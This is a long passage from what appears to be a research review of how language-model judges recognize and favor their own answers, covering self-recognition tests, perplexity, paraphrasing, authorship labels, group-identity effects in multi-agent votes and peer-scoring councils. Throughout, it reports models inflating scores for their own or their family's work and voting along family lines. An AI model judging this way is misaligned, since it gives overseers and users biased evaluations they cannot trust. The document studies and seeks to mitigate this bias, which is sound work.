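*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. In the pairwise test, a model received two summaries of the same article and had to identify the one it had written. In the single-text test, it received one summary and answered yes or no to whether it had written it. The models also judged the summaries' quality in response to separate prompts.

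Without special training, GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of humans and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could reliably distinguish its summaries only from human ones. All three models did worse when shown one text at a time. Only GPT-4 showed any real ability in that setting, and even it rarely labeled a summary as its own.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose with it, roughly along a straight line. As a control, they trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, and their results fell on the same line. Better summaries would have justified the stronger preference, but judges slightly preferred the summaries the models wrote before training.

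This suggests that recognition causes self-preference, but Panickssery and colleagues don't claim that it proves it. In both tests, the model has to choose summary 1 or summary 2, so a model that has learned to choose its own summary in one test may do the same in the other. The results from the control copies are also consistent with a third factor affecting both scores.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim text by a Qwen model as its own, then had it rank answers to general user requests. After training, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher on average. A Qwen model trained to claim GPT-OSS text ranked that text 0.33 places higher. Each model's preference therefore shifted toward the text it had learned to claim, which a better ability to recognize style wouldn't explain alone. However, the effect of recognition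 training was largest when the training format resembled the judging task, so some of it may be a learned habit of picking a certain kind of text. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the three models trained to recognize their own text, mostly ranked its own answers lower afterwards.

### Ten models and a thousand texts

Models trained to recognize their own text may not be able to do so without that training. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models without extra training, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on topics such as remote work and renewable energy. Every model then read all 1,000 texts of each length and said whether it had written each one.

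A tenth of the texts were a model's own, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. Most of the ten models did worse. Their average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, although longer texts should contain more clues.

In a second test, the models chose the author from a list of all ten names. They were right on 10.3% of the texts at one length and 10.9% at the other, compared with 10% for guessing. On the long texts, they named a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, though GPT and Claude models wrote only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models, depending on the length, ever named themselves.

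The models' written reasoning explains some of this. They tended to associate good writing with a few famous developers. GPT-5 took frequent use of "not merely" as a sign of Claude, though Gemini used the phrase most. It also sometimes ruled itself out because it thought "gpt-5" wasn't a real model yet. These mistakes reflect what the models don't know about names, and a model could in principle make them while still finding its own text familiar.

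### Why the tests disagree

A score below the 90% baseline doesn't establish that a model can't recognize its own text. A model that claims half of its own texts and only a tenth of everyone else's clearly has some ability to do so, but its accuracy in this test would be 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 90% = 86%, lower than that of a model that always answers "no". Bai and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of its own texts that a model claims with the share of its claims that are correct. The hypothetical model would score 42%, and one that claimed every text would score 18%. All ten real models scored below 30%, so any ability they had was weak.

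Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by averaging a model's success rate on its own texts with its success rate on others' texts. A model that always gives the same answer, whether "yes" or "no", therefore scores 50%. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, used this measure on short Python programs by five models. Balanced accuracy ranged from 49% to 58%. GPT-5 answered "yes" to none of 1,668 programs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast answered "yes" to most of the programs they were shown, whoever wrote them.

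The prompt can make models more likely to claim or deny authorship. Bai and colleagues asked "Did you generate this text?", and GPT-5's reasoning included the statement "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". St. Amand and colleagues told models that half of the texts were their own, which makes "yes" a more reasonable answer. A pairwise test requires the model to claim one of the two texts.

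Pairwise tests have a different weakness, because a model can score well by claiming to have written whichever text looks better. Suppose two models agree that the first one's answer is better in 80% of pairs, and each always claims the better answer as its own. The first model scores 80% and the second 20%, though neither has recognized its own writing. Testing both models reveals this, because their average score is 50%, the same as guessing.

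Barkhordar and Thapa tested seven pairs of models in both directions. GPT-5 identified its own program against DeepSeek-V3's 78.8% of the time, but DeepSeek-V3 identified its own against GPT-5's only 30.5% of the time. Average accuracy over all 14 results was 52.6%, barely above chance. Most of the models seem to have assumed that the longer, better documented program was theirs.

The 21 models tested by St. Amand and colleagues did somewhat better. The researchers estimated how accurate each model would be against a rival with the same score on Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. The estimates averaged 59.9% for pairs and 54.0% for single texts. Claude Opus 4.1, without extended reasoning, scored 72.2% on pairs and 61.5% on single texts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.0% and 51.4%. The pairwise figures are more relevant to councils because a voter sees several answers side by side.

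Even these figures may overstate recognition. A model that rates its own style highest, and picks the text it rates highest as its own, will pass the test because of its self-preference. In the pairwise tests, models that more often identified their own text as theirs also more often rated it higher. Differences in one accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other, depending on the task. This correlation would be expected whether recognition causes preference or preference causes apparent recognition.

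### Information that models don't report

A model may also carry information about authorship that it doesn't use when asked. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in three models with about eight billion parameters each. When the models judged single texts as their own or not, their average accuracies were 39.4%, 48.7% and 48.8%. The researchers then examined the list of numbers that represents each text in a model's last layer. They found the main directions in which these lists vary, separately for the model's own texts and for texts from another source. To classify a new text, their program checks which set of directions captures more of its representation, then edits the representation to push the model toward the matching answer.

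Accuracy rose to 83.3% for Qwen3-8B, 66.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 88.0% for a DeepSeek model. But in this method, the program trained on labeled examples decides who wrote the text, rather than the model. The result therefore shows that a model's internal representation contains clues to authorship, but not that the model uses them. The clues were much stronger for some authors than others. Accuracy for Qwen was 99.5% when the other texts came from humans and 65.7% when they came from Llama.

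*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a sign that models are familiar with their own text. After reading its own text, a model concentrates its predictions of what comes next on fewer options than after reading another model's text. This was still true when all the models wrote as pirates or as scientists. Familiarity doesn't necessarily help with other tasks, though. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), none of 15 models was best at detecting its own text as machine-written, and only four were significantly better on their own text than on text from other models of the same generation.

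A model that fails to identify itself as the author may still respond differently to its own text, so failing a recognition test isn't evidence that the model would vote impartially.

### A preference for predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges favor text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure is perplexity. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. If an answer to prompt $q$ consists of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, its perplexity is

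$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid q, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right).$$

If a model gave every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the text's perplexity would be 4, as if each token had been picked from four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. A model usually writes tokens to which it gives high probabilities, so its own answers tend to have low perplexity when it reads them back.

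A model's own text usually has low perplexity for it, so a judge that prefers low perplexity will favor its own answers without knowing that it wrote them. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers doesn't prevent this, because the judge's perplexity depends only on the prompt and the text. The judge is also likely to favor answers from other models that write similarly. For this reason, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) records the probability each judge assigns to each answer when measuring preferences between model families.

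Wataoka and colleagues used conversations from Chatbot Arena, in which people had compared answers from two models. GPT-4 had the largest self-preference bias of the eight judges. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. Some of this gap may come from errors in the human votes. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so the remaining 12% probably include a relatively large share of close calls and mistakes.

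The researchers tested whether judges favor their own answers because they find them more predictable. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, and compared the judges' choices within each group. Four of the six open models tested favored predictable answers more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, these four chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers, so authorship itself seemed to have little effect.

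The main gap in this evidence is that the explanation hasn't been tested on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because its perplexities weren't available. The six models that were tested are small and old. In later tests, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also preferred predictable text, but the pairs they judged didn't include their own answers.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* presents evidence against the familiarity explanation. In one experiment, judges scored selections made by themselves or other models, so there was no writing style to recognize. A judge's own selections should still have been the most familiar to it, but self-preference was no longer significant after controls for quality and judge severity. This result is weaker evidence if models don't find their own selections especially predictable. Judges also score identical content differently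 when only the stated author changes, which familiarity can't explain, but an anonymous vote has no such labels.

### Changing a few words

If style causes the bias, rewriting the answers might reduce it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Taslim Mahbub and Shi Feng tested this on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason. Five judges, from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V3, compared their own answers with those of other models. The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and the judge gave the same verdict when the answers swapped places.

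They first replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms chosen by a separate model. All five judges became better at rejecting their own wrong answers. The researchers give exact figures for four additional judges:

| Judge | Rejects its own wrong answer, original | With two synonyms | Recognizes its own answer, original | With two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
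| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The bias shrank but remained large, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The synonyms are unlikely to have made the answers worse, since human raters found no difference in quality across 500 examples, and judges reacted much less when the altered answer belonged to another model.

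Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker recognition, and judges were more likely to favor wrong answers that they recognized as their own (a correlation of 0.63). But the table fits this explanation only loosely. Mistral almost never identified its own answer, yet it chose its own wrong answer 73% of the time and improved the most after the change. Familiarity may explain the results better, because replacing a model's preferred word with a synonym usually makes the text less predictable to that model.

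### When paraphrasing backfires

The researchers then had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judges chose their own wrong answers more often than before, and also identified them as their own more often. The researchers had expected the paraphrasing to remove the remaining bias.

Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the judges relying on content instead. Once the style was equalized, the answers differed mainly in which option they supported, and a judge tends to agree with the option it chose earlier. This is the shared-mistake problem from earlier sections, and no paraphrase that preserves the meaning can solve it.

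The result also counts against a simple version of the familiarity explanation. Rewriting the competitor's answer in the judge's style should make it more predictable, and so lead the judge to favor it more, but the judge favored it less. However, a conclusion that matches the judge's own may also be more predictable, and the study didn't measure perplexity. The quality checks described above concern the synonyms, so the paraphrases may also have weakened some correct answers.

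In a further test, the judges chose between the correct option, paired with an explanation they had written for it, and their own wrong option, paired with the competitor's explanation. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, while the weaker ones became less likely to. Style and belief therefore both affect the choice, and their relative weight depends on the model.

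### What rewriting would cost a vote

Reducing harmful self-preference doesn't always make a judge more accurate. Suppose a change to the text makes a judge choose its own answer less often by the same amount $d$, whether that answer is right or wrong. If the judge's answer is the correct one on a share $a$ of the questions, its accuracy changes by

$$d(1-a) - da = d(1-2a).$$

The two synonyms broadly had the expected effect of raising accuracy for judges that are usually wrong and lowering it for judges that are usually right. Overall accuracy improved for six of the nine judges. It rose by 5.35% for Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 2.80% for DeepSeek-V3, which had the correct answer in about two thirds of its pairs. In a council of strong models, the synonyms could therefore prevent more correct self-votes than wrong ones.

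With four agents, changing two words in each agent's own answer takes four extra model calls per question. Having every agent paraphrase every competitor's answer takes twelve, and no two voters see the same list. Having one outside model rewrite every answer is simpler, and it reduced the bias in *Beyond the Surface*. But the rewritten answers carry that model's style, which could favor any agents from the same model family.

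Rewriting can also change what an answer says. Mahbub and Feng had a model restyle programs that two Llama judges had written, and 2% of the new versions gave different output in tests. If this rate held for all answers and errors were independent, about 8% of questions in a four-agent council would have at least one altered answer. That could cancel out the benefit, since the earlier rough estimate for the science questions was only four harmful self-votes in 198. The researchers could use tests to find and discard the faulty programs, but essays and medical answers can't be checked this way. A safer design is to vote on the rewritten answers and return the winner's original text, so that users never receive a rewriting error even if it misleads voters.

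Fixed rules are a safer way than a model to remove signs of authorship from code. Barkhordar and Thapa used them to remove comments, documentation and type annotations and to give local variables neutral names. The programs passed the same tests as before. GPT-5's accuracy at telling its own code from Grok's fell from 81.9% to 45.2%, although a trained classifier could still attribute most programs to the right model.

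The same rules removed the only clear self-preference in the study. Before the cleanup, Claude Haiku chose its own program over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini, as a neutral judge, chose Claude's 63.4% of the time. After the cleanup, the difference fell from 11.8 points to −1.1. Much of the original preference seems to have been for documentation, since Claude also tended to choose the documented program when neither was its own. Such a preference affects both how a model writes and how it judges, so it produces self-preference even if the model doesn't recognize its own text.

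### What hiding names can reach

Hiding names prevents the names themselves from influencing votes. This takes almost no effort and is worth doing because the models in *Know Thyself?* associated good writing with a few developers. It can also prevent a voter from finding its own answer by its label, as long as the voter no longer has access to what it wrote.

Removing names from candidate answers only partly prevents voters from recognizing their own text. Most models are poor at this, but some do better than chance. Removing names also doesn't affect a voter's preference for a certain style or for predictable text. Rewriting the answers can reduce both recognition and these preferences, but it may make the answers worse. Neither method changes a voter's assessment that its own answer is correct. When that assessment is wrong, the remedy is to use a voter that doesn't make the same mistake.

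## Experiments that show, hide or falsify authors' names

When only a text's stated author changes, any difference in how a model treats the text must come from the label or from chance. Researchers have run this test on debating agents, on judges, and on models given a false identity. In the debates, labels mostly led agents to abandon their own answers. In the main judging experiment, labeling work as the judge's own raised the work's score. Hiding authorship can therefore increase or reduce an agent's support for its own answer, depending on the task and the label.

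### Debating agents that see who wrote what

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied groups of five copies of one model. Each copy answered a question, read one other copy's answer, and answered again. The standard prompt called the agent's earlier answer "your most recent opinion" and presented the other answer as another agent's opinion. The anonymous prompt listed both in random order as "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2". The agents revised their answers rather than voting on candidate answers, so the study doesn't show how often agents vote for their own.

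The researchers looked at cases where the two answers differed and measured two things:

- **Conformity** is the share of these cases in which the agent switches to its peer's answer.
- **Obstinacy** is the share in which it repeats its own.

An agent that conforms to its peer may already have found the peer's answer plausible, so high conformity isn't necessarily a bias. To separate belief from deference, Choi and colleagues treat an agent's beliefs as weights on the possible answers. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. Reading an answer adds to its weight, by an amount that may depend on whose answer it is.

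Let $\alpha_{\text{own}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{peer}}$ be the agent's initial weights on the two answers, $w_{\text{own}}$ and $w_{\text{peer}}$ the amounts that reading them adds, and $T$ the total weight afterwards. The gap between conformity and obstinacy is

$$\frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{T}.$$

The first bracket is the difference in belief, and the second is the effect of identity. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 6 on its own answer and 4 on its peer's. If reading adds 5 to each, the weights become 11 and 9. The agent then switches 45% of the time and keeps its answer 55% of the time, so the gap is −0.10. If reading instead adds 1 to its own answer and 9 to its peer's, the weights become 7 and 13. The agent then switches 65% of the time and keeps its answer 35% of the time, so the gap is 0.30, although its initial beliefs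 were the same.

The Identity Bias Coefficient is the gap with labels minus the gap without them, or 0.40 in this example. It is positive when labels move the agent toward its peer's answer and negative when they move it toward its own. The coefficient isolates the effect of identity only if an agent that sees no labels gives both answers equal weight.

The largest effect was for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions from MMLU. Removing the labels reduced the gap between conformity and obstinacy from 0.608 (0.800 versus 0.192) to 0.024 (0.512 versus 0.488). Across five models and four sets of questions, the coefficient was positive in 18 of 20 cases, so deference to peers was much more common than sticking to one's own answer. Both exceptions were for Mistral-7B.

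Hiding the labels also made agents keep their own answers more often (higher "obstinacy") in 18 of the 20 cases, even though anonymity is usually a remedy for self-preference. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, obstinacy more than doubled.

The agents are copies of one model, so nothing in an unlabeled pair shows which copy wrote which answer, and the true gap without labels has to be zero. The measured gaps ranged from −0.157 to 0.111, presumably by chance. Such a deviation accounts for about half of the 0.307 coefficient for Llama-3.1-8B on the medical questions. Even the study's mixed groups consisted of one model playing different roles, such as doctor and programmer. In a council of different models, style could still reveal the authors, so the study doesn't show that removing labels would equalize the weights there.

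The wording of the prompt may also explain some of the deference, since an agent that switches answers may be following the instruction. Both versions end by asking the agent to "consider these agents' opinions" and give an "updated response". In the standard version, "these agents" most naturally means the others, while in the anonymous version it covers both opinions.

Deference led individual agents to abandon correct answers. On the medical questions, hiding labels made Qwen2.5-32B 64.3% less likely to give up a correct answer after reading a wrong one, but only 14.9% less likely to correct a wrong answer after reading a correct one. Yet the accuracy of the group's majority final answer barely changed for the three models in that comparison. Choi and colleagues argue that this is expected because removing labels gives the agents no new evidence about the question.

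### Hiding the answer itself

Hiding the author label on an agent's answer has a different effect from hiding the answer itself. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. After receiving advice, supposedly from another model, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed its first answer and 32.5% when "xx" replaced that answer.

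*Silent Dissent* (2026) reports a much larger effect when all of an agent's peers assert the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B adopted that answer on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't.

This could matter for how a program bars self-votes. It can leave each voter's own answer off the list, or show the answer and mark it as ineligible. The first method hides authorship better, but it may make a voter whose own answer was right more likely to accept a popular wrong answer. Neither study tested this with ballots.

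### Judges and the label "your own selection"

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models each made 30 style-free selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences. Each model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. The models' choices differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

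In the first experiment, the selections had no labels. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, averaging 4.88 for its own selections and 3.79 for the rest. But nearly every judge scored Kimi's selections among the highest, so their quality accounted for much of this gap.

The researchers therefore jointly estimated how severe each judge was, how good each model's selections were, and how many extra points judges gave themselves. With all ten judges included, the extra was 0.18 points, which was still statistically significant. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which each used just two adjacent scores for at least 81% of their ratings on each quality. Judges like these can create false self-preference, because a model that makes weak selections and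 gives everything a 5 or a 6 will seem to overrate itself when other judges score those selections lower.

A second analysis kept all ten judges and let self-preference differ between them. Average self-preference was again not significant, but it varied between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on which quality they scored. Some judges may therefore have favored themselves while others did the opposite.

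In the second experiment, the researchers matched 40 of each judge's own selections with 40 from other models that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The judge then scored every selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled "another language model", so one of the labels was always false. Neither label named a model, so no model's reputation was involved.

| Who made the selection | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
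|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.43 points, while the true author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to work labeled as their own than to work labeled as someone else's. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labeled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labeled as someone else's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but less for work labeled as its own.

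The label effect ranged from 0.19 points for Llama to 0.65 for Qwen3.6-35B. In a council of three that included both models, used such labels and averaged its scores, this difference could change the winner by reversing a quality gap of up to 0.15 points. Votes that force a choice between close answers could be more sensitive to the labels.

A follow-up used research proposals that the ten models had written and a separate model had restyled. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The effect extends to written work, though it was smaller than in the earlier experiment.

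### Telling a model that it is a different model

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, changed the identity assigned to the model instead of relabeling the work. In their main test, a word-association task, a model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, and wrote one of the names next to each word. It scored 100% if it always put its own name next to good words and the rival's next to bad ones. A score of 50% meant no preference.

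GPT-4o scored 90% against Claude and 98% against Gemini on its public website, but only 51% and 53% through the API. This is probably because the website's hidden instructions identify the model as ChatGPT and the API does not. The researchers then added one line that gave the model either its true identity or the rival's.

| Comparison | Preference for its real name when given its true identity | Same, when given the rival's identity |
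|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o against Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |

The models mostly favored whichever model they were told they were. This held even for Kingo, an invented model with no reputation. Mentioning a name in the instructions doesn't explain the result either, because "You are not ChatGPT" didn't produce the same preference for GPT and often strengthened the preference for the other model. To test whether the models were merely playing a role, the researchers also told them to be neutral, which hardly changed the results. But it is hard to rule out role-playing with this test, since a model could play ChatGPT and ignore the request for neutrality.

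Word associations don't always predict decisions. Lehr and colleagues note that GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but doesn't systematically favor men when selecting candidates for those jobs. So they also asked models to rate the safety of medical chatbots, security software built on one of the models, and job candidates who had praised one model and dismissed another.

The models rated the option linked to their assigned identity significantly higher in 20 of 24 tests, but the differences were much smaller than in the word task. When GPT-4o had the identity of ChatGPT, it gave 5.17 points out of 7 to a candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When it had Gemini's identity, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. The gap between the two scores shifted by only about a quarter of a point, whereas the word associations had almost completely reversed. Across all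 the tests, the models' ratings favored the option linked to the assigned identity 65.6% of the time.

None of these tasks asked a model to assess an answer it had written, and the identity mattered because the material mentioned models by name. In a council that hides names, a voter that has been told it is ChatGPT has no name to match with an answer. When names are visible, a voter may not know its own name, in which case the name on an answer doesn't help it recognize the answer as its own. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked through the API which version of Claude they were, both readily answered Claude 2.0.

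### Real names also carry reputations

Showing the real name of the model that wrote an answer can affect votes through that model's reputation as well as through self-preference. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects by putting false names on blog posts. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one post for each of ten titles, and each model then chose the post it judged best for each title.

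Without labels, Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time. This fell to 11.3% when the posts carried Gemini's name and rose to 51.4% when they carried Claude's. Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% under its own name and 18.5% under Gemini's. Showing true names increased Claude's self-votes and cut Gemini's by about three quarters, as both models chose their own posts more often when they were labeled as Claude's and less often when they were labeled as Gemini's. With only ten titles, the exact figures may not generalize, but self-preference alone is unlikely to explain shifts this large.

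Newer judges seem less sensitive to names. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Claude" to "Document_from_Gemini". Using the judge's own family name instead of a rival's changed the average score by −0.04 points for GPT, −0.10 for Claude and +0.05 for Gemini.

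Some effects on single documents were larger than these averages. Claude scored one document 0.75 points higher under its own name than under rival names, and another 0.56 points lower. Popov also tested 90 texts written by models from the same three families. When judges scored texts from their own family, the family name added 0.02 points for GPT and 0.16 for Gemini, with no clear effect for Claude. The type of judgment may explain part of the contrast with the blog posts, because Saraf and colleagues also found much larger shifts when judges chose a winner than when they gave scores.

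### Why the effects point in different directions

The tasks differ in whether the other author disagrees with the model. A debating agent sees another agent's different answer, and the label marks that answer as outside advice. Kumaran and colleagues found that models give opposing advice too much weight compared with supporting advice, which could explain the deference in the debates. A judge scoring one selection receives no opposing opinion, so the label mainly attributes the work to the judge or to someone else.

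The type of label also matters. "Your own" identifies the voter's answer even if the model doesn't know its own name. A name such as "Claude" adds a reputation, which can work for or against the voter's own answer. This could help explain why visible names raised GPT-5's self-voting rate in the live votes described earlier, while Gemini's self-votes fell in the blog experiment.

Labeling a peer's group can change how much weight an agent gives the same answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models a wrong answer that seven peers had supposedly given. The groups were model families, AI and humans, or arbitrary colors. On average, the models adopted the answer 13.3% of the time without group labels, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another. An agent may therefore defer to a peer from its own family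 but resist one from another. When the models reasoned before answering, the three rates were 6.7%, 8.1% and 5.6%, and the differences were no longer significant on average.

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9 or 12 agents from several model families discussed GPQA-Diamond questions and elected a leader, whose answer became the group's. When agents could see each other's model family, their votes tended to align within families. When the researchers shuffled the family labels, the votes mostly followed the false labels, so shared writing style can't explain the alignment. In a related election without a correct answer, groups also split when the labels were color names instead of model families.

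### What a designer gains and loses by hiding names

Hiding family labels kept reputations out of the vote and improved results in Del Giudice and colleagues' elections. Groups of 9 agents were 9% less likely to reach a correct answer with labels than without them, and groups of 12 were 11% less likely. Some of this loss may come from groups that failed to elect a leader in time, and smaller groups may behave differently.

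A council can hide authors' names by giving each answer a separate letter, shuffled for every question. Agents in those elections could still tell who had sent each message, and the harm came from labels that several agents shared. A council should therefore avoid labels such as "Team Blue" that put agents into groups. It should also avoid phrases such as "your answer" if it wants to prevent the score increase that the "own" label caused.

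Agents may hold on to their own wrong answers more often, as the increase in obstinacy suggests. This matters most when agents discuss and revise their answers before voting. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) tested debate for cleaning data and found that a critic that could see role labels hedged its objections, while a critic without them rejected faulty proposals outright. Accuracy on individual table cells was 91.5% with labels and 89.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

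Hiding names can also remove useful information about expertise. Choi and colleagues tested this with copies of Qwen2.5-7B in different roles. On medical questions, hiding the labels reduced the rate at which agents adopted the Doctor's answer from 52% to 35%, and the Assistant's from 64% to 43%. Both roles were about 80% accurate on their own, so the labels carried little information about expertise in this case. If one agent is much better at a subject, it is safer to keep that information out of the prompts and have the program give that agent's vote more weight, based on its measured accuracy.

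Popov also measured self-preference without labels, by comparing the scores judges gave their own family's texts with the scores predicted from each judge's general severity and the texts' quality. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its family's texts 0.34 points higher than predicted and Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its family's texts 0.28 lower. For GPT and Gemini, this difference was several times the effect of adding the family's name, so hiding names would have left most of their self-preference in place.

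## Studies in which every model scores every other

If every model in a group scores every answer, each answer gets one score from the model that wrote it and one from each of the others. The self-minus-peer gap is the self-score minus the average peer score. Both are for the same answer, so a model doesn't get a larger gap just because it writes better answers. Researchers can also calculate the ranking with and without self-scores to see whether it changes.

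The peers' average can be wrong, so a model that correctly credits its own answer for a strength its peers miss has a positive gap without being biased.

### Twenty models in 2024

*Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this kind, with 20 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and three of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models. The models expanded short scenarios into 100 dilemmas about personal conflicts, such as a falling-out between friends. Each model gave advice on every dilemma, and all 20 judged the advice. To keep the number of comparisons manageable, judges compared each answer only with that of a reference model, Qwen1.5-32B. They saw each pair in both orders. Scores run from 0 to 100, with the reference model fixed at 50.

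Twelve of the 20 models scored themselves higher than the whole council did, and six scored themselves lower. The average difference was only 3 points. Llama 3 8B overrated itself most, by 21 points, while Claude 3 Opus underrated itself by 8.

Some of this overrating may be noise. The average judge kept its preference in only 49% of pairs when the answers swapped places. The researchers counted the other pairs as ties, which pulls scores toward 50, so a weak model that judges inconsistently will seem to overrate itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came last with a council score of 11.6, overrated itself by 14 points, but the figure fell to −2 when the researchers kept only consistent verdicts. For Llama 3 8B, the figure rose from 21 to 55 points, so noise is a less likely explanation, although the model was consistent on only about a quarter of its pairs.

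### Twelve models under three conditions

Margalit and colleagues used newer models in *Agents-as-Peers*, which they first posted in February 2026 as *PeerRank*. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote 35 questions on subjects from logic puzzles to current events. Every model answered all 420 questions and then scored all the answers from 1 to 10. A complete round produces 55,440 scores for peers' answers and 5,040 self-scores.

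The models judged the answers under three conditions. In the baseline, the program hid the names and shuffled the answers. In another condition it shuffled the answers but showed the names, and in the last it hid the names but kept the order fixed.

Most models scored their own answers higher than their peers scored them. Several gave their own answers about the same scores as their peers did, and a few gave lower ones.

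Showing names raised the scores of well-known models. The researchers calculated this effect from peers' scores only, so it reflects reputation rather than self-preference.

Answers in the first position gained 0.39 points on average, while those in ninth position lost 0.12. In a council that never changes the order, this could matter more than self-preference, because position can affect all twelve judges' scores for an answer, while self-preference affects only the score from the model that wrote it. A model would have to add 4.7 points to its score for its own answer to raise that answer's average by 0.39.

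Models could also gain an advantage by writing questions that suit them. On average, peers scored a model's answers to its own questions only 0.04 points higher than its answers to other questions. The difference was 0.41 for Gemini 3 Pro and −0.47 for Grok 4.1 Fast.

### Why generous judges seem to favor themselves

The self-minus-peer gap also depends on judge severity. A judge that gives everyone an extra point gives itself that point too. In the scoring model from the section on counting, a self-score is the answer's quality $q_j$ plus the judge's generosity $g_j$ and its self-preference $b_j$. If generosity averages zero across $N$ judges, the peers' average for the same answer is $q_j - g_j/(N-1)$. The gap is therefore

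$$b_j + \frac{N}{N-1}\,g_j.$$

A smaller test shows how much this can matter. Five models scored one another's answers to 100 questions, with names hidden and answers shuffled. Caura.ai, where several of the paper's authors work, published the results in *Opus 5 won. Fable 5 forfeited* (2026). The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Peers' average | Self-minus-peer gap | Average with self-score |
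|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.87 | +0.28 | 8.93 |
| Kimi K3 | 8.17 | +0.48 | 8.27 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.11 | +0.53 | 8.22 |
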